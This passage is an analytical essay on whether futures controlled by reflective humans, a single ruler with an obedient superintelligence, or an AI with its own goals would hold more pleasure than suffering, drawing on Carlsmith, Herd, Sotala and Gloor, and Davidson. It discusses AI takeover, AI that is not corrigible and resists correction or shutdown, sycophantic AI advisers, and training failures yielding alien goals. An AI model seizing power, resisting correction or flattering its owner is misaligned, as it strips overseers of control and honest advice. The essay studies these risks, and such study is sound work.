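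### Which idealised self to trust

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines this problem by imagining "Galaxy Joe", a version of Carlsmith with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to create intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which he says are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or gone mad by the ordinary Joe's standards. A subjectivist can't settle this by asking what is really valuable, because the idealised self's attitudes are supposed to determine that.

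Small choices about how to reflect could have large effects. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether to read it as part of their reflection, knowing that the change it causes looks like brainwashing to them now but will seem like insight once they have read it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process of reflection. The first is to pick one that anybody should accept, such as giving people full information. But full information doesn't settle which of their conflicting desires people should keep, and the order in which they learn things might change what they conclude. The second is to use whatever process the person already favours. But people can have conflicting preferences about this too, and some would choose a process that protects their false beliefs. The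 third is to use the process they would favour after reflecting, but this is circular, since a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that nobody can leave these decisions to a hypothetical better self. At some point people have to choose what to value and whom to trust. Two controllers with identical starting values might therefore reflect differently and create very different worlds, so we can predict less than it seems from knowing only that a controller will reflect first.

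### Why it is easier to agree about agony

Ordinary Joe and Galaxy Joe disagree about nearly everything, but neither wants a world of agony. The puppies would enjoy themselves, and the mirrors would feel nothing if they aren't conscious. Forethought's argument is about missing the best futures, but a controller can fall far short of them and still create more pleasure than suffering.

One thoughtful person's utopia may contain more pleasure than suffering even if another considers it a disaster. *For A Deep Reflection* contrasts two theories about populations. "Totalists" add up everyone's welfare. On "critical-level" views, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose a controller creates a trillion minds, each with 0.1 units more pleasure than suffering. If welfare is pleasure minus suffering, a totalist counts this as 100 billion units of good, while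 a critical-level theorist with a threshold of 0.5 counts it as 400 billion units of bad. Both can agree that the minds' total pleasure exceeds their total suffering by 100 billion units.

People with very different visions of the future can still agree on what to avoid. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want human values to last for ever with people who want radically different successors to take over. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from advanced AI.

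Yudkowsky's original proposal required much less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Under such a rule, a strong objection to agony would be close to a veto. But Yudkowsky decided while writing not to fix the rule in advance, because requiring too much agreement might stop people from replacing a flawed first design.

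A more direct reason to expect agreement about agony is that, even without moral facts, people might converge on valuing experiences that attract those who have them and disvaluing experiences that repel them. Forethought replies that this isn't enough, because people value intense exercise and sad films, which can be unpleasant. That is a good reason to doubt that everyone would agree on the best experiences, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would agree about agony, since people choose the exercise and can stop. The random walk is also misleading here, because every direction in it is equally likely, whereas anyone who imagines agony accurately will keep finding the same reason to avoid it.

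Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, even if they disagreed about other things. He accepts that an agent could coherently want to maximise suffering, and that subjectivists cannot show it is mistaken. The agreement he expects among his idealised selves therefore depends on their starting from something like human psychology.

Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, is also fairly relaxed about this kind of controller, despite giving a lot of weight to preventing suffering. He expects most future suffering to come from irreversible events that happen while compassionate people are not in control, and he worries much less about careful thinkers who carry out their considered plans. This is only a judgement, but it is consistent with the reasons to expect agreement about agony.

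### Thoughtful views that permit a lot of suffering

A controller can agree that agony is bad and still allow a great deal of it, because it values other things more or ignores some of the beings who suffer.

Some people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering benefits nobody. Reflection of Yudkowsky's kind should remove vengeful wishes that people are ashamed of, like Fred's wish to kill Steve, but it wouldn't remove a principle that they still endorse after thinking it through. How much this matters depends mostly on whether the punishment ends. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 people, one suffers 100 times as intensely as each of the others enjoys life, for the same length of time. The others' total happiness is still almost ten times as great as that suffering. But if the others live for 100 years and the wrongdoer suffers for a million, the suffering outweighs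 the happiness even if the two are equally intense. Some religious traditions teach that punishment after death is endless, and a controller that forbade its advisers to question such a doctrine might decide to carry it out.

Someone who values wild nature for its own sake might also know exactly how it feels to starve and still think that an untouched forest is worth the suffering in it. More information wouldn't change their mind, because they haven't made a factual mistake. A controller with this view might spread wildlife to other planets. That could add more suffering than happiness, since Groff and Ng's corrected model leaves open whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. The danger is smaller if the controller values the species and the landscape, because it could relieve hunger and disease while preserving both. But if it values nature's freedom from interference, it will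 refuse to help.

Indifference to some minds is probably the greatest danger, because it is common and the neglected minds could be extremely numerous. Reflection should correct indifference that rests on factual errors, such as a false belief that fish can't feel pain. But a person could accept that a digital worker suffers and still care only about biological humans. Yudkowsky's proposal would initially extrapolate only human volitions and leave humans to decide whether to include chimpanzees. His argument that hatreds cancel out doesn't solve this problem, because humans who don't care about digital workers don't oppose one another, and the calculation excludes the workers' own volitions.

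Yudkowsky describes almost exactly this failure. In his example, only 20% of people care about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer do anything they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. This rule would pass because it harms no one whose wishes count. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI took control. But he doesn't think the programmers should rewrite the result to suit themselves, because that would amount to taking over the world.

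The kind minority might still win better treatment for digital minds. Forethought points out that they could bargain for it if most people care little about digital minds and treating them well takes few resources. Yudkowsky's scheme also gives strong wishes more weight than weak ones. If the 80% only want cheap computing, they would lose almost nothing from a ban on torture and have little reason to resist it. They would be much harder to persuade if they cared about being free to use their own machines as they liked.

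## One person in command of an obedient superintelligence

If one person controls an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, nobody can vote that person out, and no soldier or official can obstruct an order. A minority that cares about digital minds can bargain with an indifferent majority, but it has little to offer a ruler who already commands everything. Whether happiness exceeds suffering then depends mostly on the ruler's character and on how unchallenged power changes it over time.

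### The case for trusting a secure ruler

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, is cautiously optimistic about a single ruler with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and thinks the vast majority qualify, including most psychopaths. Their behavior depends heavily on their circumstances. Fighting for power makes them worse, and past rulers could never safely stop fighting for it. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, so he had reason to be ruthless. A ruler with a loyal ASI and no rivals would have nothing to fear.

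Herd also blames most of the suffering under past rulers on greed and ignorance, more than on sadism. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. Russian nobles facing financial ruin seem to have treated their serfs worst. Under Khrushchev, a Soviet party chief promised to triple his region's meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. A superintelligence could have warned Khrushchev that the promise was absurd. Its owner would need nobody's labour or land, and could make every subject rich with a single instruction.

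Herd expects the ruler to improve over decades or centuries, with help from an honest adviser and from critics who pose no threat. Herd sums this up as "secure power probably purifies". The post gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good outcomes and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones, mainly because a truly horrible person might take control. Herd says these numbers are very uncertain. They also don't directly estimate whether happiness would exceed suffering, because the post calls a future "good" if its inhabitants and thoughtful people today would mostly approve of it.

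The historical evidence is thin, because Herd's knowledge of Russian serfdom comes entirely from asking two AI models. Herd doesn't recommend putting one person in charge, and would rather nobody built such an AI until people understand it much better. Herd defends a single ruler mainly as less dangerous than giving many people AIs that could each take over the world.

### Whether safety makes people kind

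Herd developed the argument in a written debate with a more pessimistic opponent, who also uses Leopold as an example. Leopold treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly, so his character can't explain the difference. The opponent thinks he abused the Congolese because he had more power over them, whereas Herd would attribute the abuse to the profit from rubber. This case alone can't show which explanation is right, because the Congolese were both more helpless than the Belgians and more profitable to exploit.

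The opponent adds that a ruler who no longer needs people might not keep them alive, and could use spare resources to create creatures the ruler likes better. Replacing people would be a catastrophe for everyone now living, but if the new creatures were happy and numerous, happiness could still far outweigh suffering. A ruler might also try to remake people to fit a religion or an ideology, even with entirely good intentions.

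Herd and the opponent disagree most sharply about advice. The opponent expects rulers to demand a yes-man, as they always have. Herd replies that a competent superintelligence would flatter its owner only on request, and the owner would remember having made the request. But in a footnote to the same post, Herd concedes that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and will therefore tell their AIs to be sycophantic. This weakens the claim that rulers will become better people, which depends on their hearing things they would rather not hear, though it doesn't affect the claim that security removes reasons for cruelty. Comfort may also remove the motive to change. A person with unlimited entertainment and no problems could put off moral reflection forever, and reflection might not lead to kindness anyway.

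A commenter on Herd's post calls the argument wishful thinking, saying that a good person won't hurt others even when tempted, and that removing the temptation doesn't make anyone good. Herd replies that the ruler needn't be good in that sense. Even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, Herd argues, and this is enough to make the future good on average once there is no profit in harming others.

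This reply works fairly well for people the ruler notices, but less well for beings the ruler never thinks about. Egg farmers presumably have more empathy than sadism too, but their hens still suffer. Herd lists among the main risks a failure to recognise that AIs can suffer, but expects rulers to correct such mistakes more readily than farmers do, because rulers gain nothing from them. A single ruler could free every caged hen with one order, but somebody would still have to bring the hens to the ruler's attention.

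80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, agrees that a leader who was certain to stay in power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents. That leaves irrational reasons such as spite and fanatical ideology. But the guide also says that, with such security, even a ruler with good intentions would have no incentive to keep serving other people once their interests became inconvenient, and would suffer no consequences for abandoning them.

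### The argument from abundance

Most people are selfish but also slightly generous. According to the argument from abundance, someone like this will give nearly everything away if they become rich enough, because selfish wants are soon met. A second house improves the owner's life less than the first did, while the thousandth person they help may benefit as much as the first.

Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is a × ln(s) + b × g, where s is what they spend on themselves, g is what they spend on others, and a and b measure how much they care about each. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds a/s, which shrinks as s grows, while an extra dollar spent on others always adds b. The ruler will therefore spend on themselves until s reaches a/b, and give away the rest. If a/b is $1 billion, a person with $100 million gives nothing, a person with $2 billion gives half, and a person with $1 trillion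 gives 99.9%, even though all three have the same values.

Forethought accepts that most of a vast fortune will go to whichever wants fade most slowly, but points out that these may have nothing to do with helping anyone. A person might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to see ever more shrines to their own image. If the ruler in the formula gets slightly more satisfaction from a dollar spent on shrines than from a dollar spent on other people, and never tires of shrines, all the surplus goes to shrines. An ideology could use up the surplus in the same way.

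A ruler who wanted shrines would only waste resources, unless the builders suffered. One who wanted endless blissful copies of themselves would raise net happiness, and one who wanted to impose an ideology could raise or lower it, depending on what the ideology demanded.

Forethought tests whether vast wealth would make people more generous by looking at today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. If their wealth earns a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give about $50 billion a year to charity, roughly 6% of that assumed income. In rich countries, the share people give may even fall as they get richer. Forethought says this "weakly suggests" that vast wealth won't make people much more generous.

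The evidence is weak, because some billionaires may be planning to give most of their money away later, and all of them have rivals, whereas the ruler would have none. It still counts against the claim that almost everything would go to others, but much less against the claim that happiness would outweigh suffering. If a ruler spent 6% of all resources on happiness, and each unit of resources produced one unit of it, the other 94% would have to cause about 0.064 units of suffering per unit on average to cancel the benefit. A real ruler's charity might produce less happiness than this, since plenty of philanthropy isn't aimed at making anyone happier.

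Looking after the people who are already alive would take almost none of the ruler's resources. One star could power roughly 10²⁵ minds, and a trillionth of that number is about a thousand minds for every person alive today. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues on similar grounds that most people might be all right even under the most extreme dictator. That is plausible if the dictator has any goodwill at all. But existing people would account for a tiny part of all experience, so the balance of happiness and suffering would depend on what the ruler did with the remaining resources.

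### Who ends up in command

Herd's claim that most people are basically good is about people in general, but whoever seizes a superintelligence won't be a random person. Suppose a fraction p of people are sadistic, and such people are r times as likely as others to end up in charge. The chance that the ruler is sadistic is then:

> r × p ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

If 1% of people are sadistic and sadism doesn't affect who wins power, the chance that the winner is a sadist is 1%. If sadists are five times as likely to win as other people, the chance is about 5%, and if they are fifty times as likely, it is about a third.

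Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe four "dark" traits that tend to occur together. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of these traits. They suspect that malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders, because such people tend to want power more and may be better at getting it. For example, someone reluctant to betray or murder will be at a serious disadvantage in a violent struggle for control.

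*What is malevolence?* (2024) collects later evidence. One analysis of 16 samples, totalling 11,497 adults, found a psychopathy rate of 4.5%. The rate was 12.9% among managers, executives and certain other professionals. Both figures depend on the test. Psychologists who used a stricter checklist, which emphasises criminal behaviour, found a rate of 1.2% in the general population.

There is also some direct evidence about politicians. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a short questionnaire about general dark traits, which used a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is large, but students aren't typical of the public, and people can lie on such questionnaires, which the most dangerous candidates would have the most reason to do. The University of Amsterdam's *Politicians' dark personalities deepen political divisions* (2025) describes a study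 of more than 90 prominent politicians and voters' attitudes in 40 national elections, which linked dark traits in politicians to greater hostility between political camps. These politicians still had to win votes, so the study can't show how they would behave without elections.

Nobody knows how strongly a race to control a superintelligence would select for dark traits such as sadism. If a person had to pass through three stages to reach supreme power, and each stage tripled a sadist's odds relative to everyone else's, there would be a 21% chance that the winner was a sadist, even if sadists made up only 1% of the population. Some dark traits also hold people back. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, and narcissists can lose support once others see through them. The likelihood of bad traits also depends on how the person gains power. 80,000 Hours thinks a person willing to seize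 power by force is quite likely to have other bad traits, but it also considers the case of someone who reluctantly takes control to end a dangerous race between AI developers.

Ordinary people can be malicious too. *What is malevolence?* cites a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them, and 21% would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. "Some people" might mean only one person they hate. Someone who wants one person to suffer can still wish nearly everyone else well, which would make them basically good by Herd's definition, but as a ruler they could act on that wish to cause suffering.

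### Whether a bad ruler would improve

Herd's optimism relies on people changing for the better, but Herd accepts that truly horrible people might never improve, however safe or well informed they are. Althaus and Baumann give some reasons to agree. Malevolent traits seem fairly stable throughout life, genes partly influence them, and no established treatment exists.

A superintelligence might find a treatment for dark traits, but the ruler would have to want it. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which even people with relatively high levels of these traits tended to rate them as unlikeable. Some such people might ask for treatment, but others endorse their own cruelty, and an obedient AI would presumably help them keep it.

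*Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people in more democratic countries describe themselves as kinder and more empathetic, and as having fewer dark traits. This fits Herd's view that good circumstances make people kinder. Safety and freedom may improve people, or kinder people may be better at sustaining democracy. Either way, the finding is about citizens, and it doesn't show that holding absolute power has the same effect as living in a free country.

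### What dictators can and cannot teach us

Dictators are the closest historical examples of a single ruler. Althaus and Baumann give evidence that some of the worst enjoyed cruelty for its own sake. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. According to one biography, Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and repeatedly watched a film of their deaths. All three also devoted enormous resources to cults of personality, which makes Forethought's example of endless shrines seem less far-fetched.

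These cases show that people with such traits can reach the top of large states, but not how often this happens, because historians pay more attention to the worst rulers. Althaus and Baumann also warn that we may look harder for malice in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025) tried to be more systematic by asking experts to rate psychopathic traits in the political leaders of the Cold War. The scores were highly reliable when averaged across raters, but the experts could all have been wrong in the same way if they had read the same biographies.

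A ruler's personality is also hard to separate from the system around it. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, which suggests that character matters. Althaus and Baumann name several people who gained power in fairly autocratic systems and used it comparatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. But they grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly shaped history more than the personalities of individual leaders.

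A superintelligence would remove both the main causes of past rulers' misrule and the main limits on their cruelty. Herd stresses that past rulers were afraid and badly informed, so they may have been crueller than a secure ruler would be. But they also needed other people. A LessWrong post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, notes that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could stall, while AI agents could be far more loyal. Dictators also died. Stalin's death in 1953 ended the worst of his terror, but a ruler with advanced technology might live for millions of years, or leave behind an AI that followed the same wishes for ever. The historical record therefore can't show whether a ruler with a superintelligence would on average be better or worse than past dictators, but it gives good reason to expect more extreme outcomes.

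### When a small chance of cruelty offsets a large chance of kindness

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the ruler is mildly kind, and produces K units more happiness than suffering. There is a 5% chance that the ruler is sadistic or vengeful, and produces C units more suffering than happiness. Then:

> expected total = 0.95 × K − 0.05 × C

If the ruler has a 19 in 20 chance of being kind and a 1 in 20 chance of being cruel, the expected total is zero when the cruel ruler would do 19 times as much harm as the kind one would do good. If the cruel ruler would do 20 times as much, the expected total is slightly negative, even though the future would most likely be happy.

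| Chance of a cruel ruler | Break-even ratio of C to K |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 |

The first and third rows are the ends of Herd's range for very bad outcomes. Even a ratio of 19 to 1 may not be a comfortable margin, because mild kindness doesn't use many resources. If the kind ruler uses 1% of all resources for happiness, the cruel one needs to use only 19% for suffering to offset it, assuming equal amounts of happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce.

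The size of each ruler's ambitions matters even more than these probabilities. Cruelty, like selfishness, may have a limit. A vengeful ruler might have a limited number of enemies, and *What is malevolence?* leaves open whether powerful sadists would want to cause suffering that they couldn't watch. The next table compares three pairs of rulers, using the estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star. One unit is the happiness of one contented person, and suffering is equally intense unless noted.

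| The kind ruler creates | The cruel ruler creates | Ratio of C to K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion contented people | A million victims, each suffering 1,000 times as intensely | 0.01 |
| 100 billion contented people | 10²⁵ suffering minds | 100 trillion |
| 10²³ contented minds | 2 × 10²⁴ suffering minds | 20 |

In the first row, a 5% chance of cruelty hardly affects the expected total, although the victims' lives would be unimaginably bad. In the second row, even a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of cruelty would be enough to offset the good done by a kind ruler. The second row should worry an optimist most, because an ordinarily kind person could easily make Earth delightful and see no reason to fill the galaxy with strangers.

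Many people want their enemies to suffer, but hardly anyone wants to create trillions of new beings just to hurt them, so a ruler that cruel should be very rare. If a kind ruler would act on an equally large scale, the relevant risk is a ruler this cruel, and the chance of that could be far below 5%. Herd expects most people who reflect for long enough to want well-being for others on a large scale, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. That would favour the optimist, but it is a guess, because no such people have ever existed.

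Sharing control among a few people would reduce the risk. If three people must decide by majority, and each independently has a 5% chance of being cruel, the chance that at least two are cruel is about 0.7%, and the break-even ratio rises to about 137 to 1. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because people who seize power together usually know one another, and a cruel leader may choose cruel allies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that the best number of people to hold power is between ten thousand and a million, but that range is for achieving a near-best future, which is much harder than achieving a positive total.

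The 95% chance of a kind ruler in the example also depends on everyone who isn't cruel being kind. Suppose half of those rulers are indifferent instead. They build an economy of digital workers without asking how the workers feel, and cause half as much net suffering as a kind ruler would create happiness (K). Before counting the cruel ruler, the expected total is then 0.475 × K minus 0.2375 × K, or 0.2375 × K. A 5% chance of a cruel ruler would cancel this if that ruler caused only 4.75 times as much suffering as a kind one would create happiness. If the indifferent rulers caused as much suffering as the kind ones created happiness, the expected total would be negative even if the cruel ruler caused only a little net suffering.

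## An AI in control with goals of its own

Even a human ruler who neglects digital workers knows what pain is like, but an AI in control might have goals that have nothing to do with how anyone feels. It might instead have learned human values, either well or almost correctly. These three kinds of AI would produce very different amounts of pleasure and suffering, and some writers think the one that almost shares our values could be the worst.

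### Why a very intelligent AI might not care about feelings

The usual example of an AI with alien goals is one that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that if such an AI surpasses humans in every field, it must surpass them in ethics too, so it should realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and choose a better goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, disagrees. A paperclip-maximising AI could compare its goal with another, such as preserving ecosystems, only by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its current goal would nearly always produce more, so the AI would keep it. If it switched because ecosystems seemed worthier, then it was never simply a paperclip maximiser. Häggström allows for a few exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens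 to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal.

This argument is convincing for an AI with one clear, fixed goal, but weaker for an AI with conflicting drives, which would have to decide which ones to keep. Häggström also accepts that moral realism leaves some questions open. But if externalists are right that someone can believe a moral truth without being moved by it, an AI could know the whole truth about ethics and still keep making paperclips.

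The optimist's argument depends on the controller's values correlating with human ones, and in this scenario they don't. In the earlier example of factories run by digital minds, a controller that values only output has no preference between the plan with 10 units of net suffering and the plan with 200, because both produce the same output. If caring for the workers reduced output even slightly, the controller would choose the plan with 200.

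The AI wouldn't make hedonium either. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that Shulman's argument makes net suffering look unlikely unless an uncompassionate singleton prevents anyone from making optimised happiness. A paperclip maximiser would prevent this, because it would use the matter and energy for paperclips. The balance of pleasure and suffering would then depend almost entirely on side effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls very large-scale suffering that arises as a side effect an "incidental" risk, as opposed to deliberate harm or suffering from natural processes.

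### Workers, subprograms and simulations

An AI running a galaxy would need many helpers, from mining robots to programs that allocate energy. Sotala and Gloor use Brian Tomasik's term "suffering subroutines" for helpers that can suffer. Pain steers animals away from damage, and its evolution suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. If it is, the AI might build workers that feel pain just because they work better. Humans have some empathy for those who work for them, but it evolved among creatures that had to get along with one another, and an AI without equals would not have to.

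It is harder to say whether the workers would also feel pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Negative emotions prompt specific responses to specific problems, as when fear makes an animal flee or disgust makes it get rid of something. Joy makes an animal play, which helps it gain skills and friends. A controller would want its workers to respond correctly to problems but might not want them to have friends or resources of their own, so it could make them able to feel fear but not joy.

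This is speculative, since the theory is about human emotions, and the controller would presumably want some of its workers to explore and learn. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined minds that run on "gradients of bliss", guided by differences in how good they feel and never suffering. An indifferent AI would use whichever design worked best, regardless of whether its workers suffered, and nobody knows which design that is.

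Simulations are another possible source of suffering. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in situations to study human psychology, and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent aliens arise, and repeat the suffering of wild animals in the process.

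One such simulation would use very little of the AI's computing power. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, for 30 years each. On Bostrom's estimates, a computer powered by one star could simulate all those brains in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. If the AI used just a millionth of that computer, it could repeat the whole human past every ten seconds. Simulating the animals too would take more computing power. The number of simulations therefore matters far more than the contents of any one of them, and an AI that wanted only information would learn less from each repetition. It is unclear whether simulated wild animals would suffer more than they enjoyed, just as it is for real ones.

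### Why the total might be close to zero

An efficient optimiser might need very few minds that feel anything. Animals learn from pain because their genes can't encode a response to every danger in advance. A superintelligence could work out the best design for a mining robot once and copy it, and the robots might need little or no feeling. Machines that make only paperclips would also have little need for social lives, imagination or a sense of self.

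The strength of this reply depends on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor note that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering requires something special, such as a mind having a particular kind of model of itself. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that doesn't care about suffering is much more likely to create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. Researchers don't agree on a theory of consciousness that would settle this.

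Even if the reply is right, the total could be close to zero only in relative terms. If the AI used a trillionth of its computing power for minds that can suffer, there would still be ten trillion such minds per star on Bostrom's figures. Their suffering would be negligible compared with the pleasure the same star could have supported, but it could be far greater than all the suffering in history. Judged only by whether the total is above zero, this future would be negative, because the AI makes no happy minds to offset the unhappy ones.

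Most indifferent AIs would therefore probably produce little happiness or suffering compared with what is possible. If pain turns out to be more useful than pleasure for controlling workers, that small amount is likely to include more suffering than happiness.

### Whether a near miss could be worse than a complete miss

Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI with goals slightly different from those that would create a utopia could cause much more suffering than an AI with goals completely unlike ours. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to fill the universe with minds, but an AI with nearly human values does. If it is wrong about how those minds should live, it will repeat the mistake on an enormous scale.

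In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from historical records, or wrongly predicted how people's values would develop, might give too much weight to some equally odd concern and allow suffering for its sake. It might also pick up the human desire to punish, or the habit of treating suffering as noble.

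The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare four AIs, each controlling one star. A positive score means that the average mind feels more pleasure than suffering.

| What the AI wants | Minds | Average experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values, learned correctly | 10²⁴ | +10 | 10²⁵ |
| Human values without any love of beauty | 10²⁴ | +5 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Human values with too much respect for hardship | 10²⁴ | −1 | −10²⁴ |
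| Paperclips | 10¹³ | −10 | −10¹⁴ |

On average, the minds in the third row suffer a tenth as much as the paperclip maximiser's workers, but there are so many of them that their total suffering is ten billion times as great.

The table also shows that a near miss needn't be bad. An AI with no love of beauty would build a drab but happy world. Human values have many parts, and losing most of them would make the future less good but not miserable. The dangerous errors are those that keep the AI's wish to create minds but weaken its concern for how those minds feel.

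So some near misses are quite plausibly worse than almost any complete miss, but this doesn't mean that near misses are worse on average. If every near miss resembled either the second or the third row, the expected total would be negative only if more than five-sixths of them were the harmful kind. If the average mind in the third row scored −10 instead of −1, that threshold would drop to one-third. Sotala and Gloor make a good case that harmful near misses are possible, but give no estimate of how common they would be.

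The most extreme near miss is a reversed sign. An AI that contains a complete description of what humans value would need only one small change to aim for the opposite, and might then fill the universe with dolorium. Sotala and Gloor report that Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard in 2017, which is never to give the AI a complete description. An AI that doesn't know what people consider worse than death can't aim for it by accident. But such an AI couldn't build the best possible future either, so developers who hoped for one would be tempted to give it the complete description anyway. Developers should notice a reversed goal in early tests because the AI would behave so badly, but a reversal after lock-in would be much harder to correct.

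It may also be easier to avoid a terrible future than to create an ideal one. Getting all of human values right may require a great many details, whereas a goal of avoiding causing vast suffering might require only a few. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving the AI such a goal as a fallback that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks.

### An AI that holds human values well

An AI that had learned human values correctly should behave much like the reflective controller or the world republic, so it should have the same strengths and weaknesses. Sotala and Gloor expect it to prevent suffering subroutines and mind crime, because both go against what most people want.

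But some of Sotala and Gloor's routes to suffering don't require the AI to make any mistake. Its makers might tell it to care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs. It would then be free to mistreat everything else, including its own subprograms. Or they might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy and let the owners do whatever they like there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty by some owners. Happiness could still outweigh suffering if more owners used their galaxies to make others happy, but nobody could stop the cruel ones.

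Even an AI that wanted the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering might create a great many suffering workers. Bostrom gives one estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If the AI took that figure literally and needed a year to design robots that couldn't suffer, the delay would lose about 3 × 10²¹ lives. It might well send out robots that suffered rather than wait. Happiness would still far exceed suffering overall, because the AI would accept this suffering only to create more happiness. People who hold an asymmetric view, on which suffering counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure, would have much more reason to object.

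### Whether an AI would be a better ruler than a human

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. He begins with the average person and the average AI. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from selfishness during their own lives. Developers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them far more closely than society can watch a person. Davidson finds today's models much nicer and more patient than people, and he expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

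If an AI seizes power, its training has probably failed in some way, so its values are likely to be worse than the average AI's. A human who seizes power is also likely to have worse values than the average person, but Davidson thinks we may need to lower our expectations more for AIs because we know much less about what their values will be.

Even if AIs are kinder than humans on average, the AIs that try to seize power could be less kind than the humans who do. Suppose we score values by kindness, with the average human at 0 and higher scores being kinder. Human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, because we are more uncertain about AIs' values. If only those who score below −2 try to take over, the humans who try average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

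Davidson then partly withdraws this argument. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's right to decide. A benevolent AI might take over because it thinks it can do more good that way. Developers could give an AI kind aims but fail to make it "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. If seizing power were unrelated to how kind an AI's aims are, the AIs in the example would keep their average of 1. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and the original argument, but nobody knows where.

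Davidson also expects a human who seizes the world to be more self-obsessed than most people, and possibly sadistic or vengeful. These are the traits that make malevolent human rulers so dangerous. An AI with strange goals would have no grudges. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence, since a superintelligence should make fewer disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats, but admits that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Davidson tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

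The comparison is about how good a future would be by human standards, so it doesn't directly show which ruler is more likely to produce a positive total. A human ruler is probably more likely than an indifferent AI to create modest happiness, but also more likely to create agony deliberately. Someone could agree with Davidson that human takeover is worse in expectation and still think it is more likely than AI takeover to end with more pleasure than suffering.

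### Replies to Davidson

Davidson raises one of the main objections, which is that developers may increasingly train AIs on automated tasks such as writing software, where a computer scores the results and kindness doesn't raise the score. This could produce drives such as making progress minute by minute, using resources well, and avoiding anything unnecessary for the task. An AI with only these drives would be close to the indifferent controller, and might regard its workers' happiness as unnecessary. Davidson expects some training in kindness to survive alongside these drives, so that the AI would waste much of the future but still create a lot of value.

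Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong, where *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also appeared, were often less hopeful. One thought the arguments showed that human takeover would be better in expectation. Another pointed out that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and saw no reason to expect humans to recognise those goals. Davidson, by contrast, had argued that the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn.

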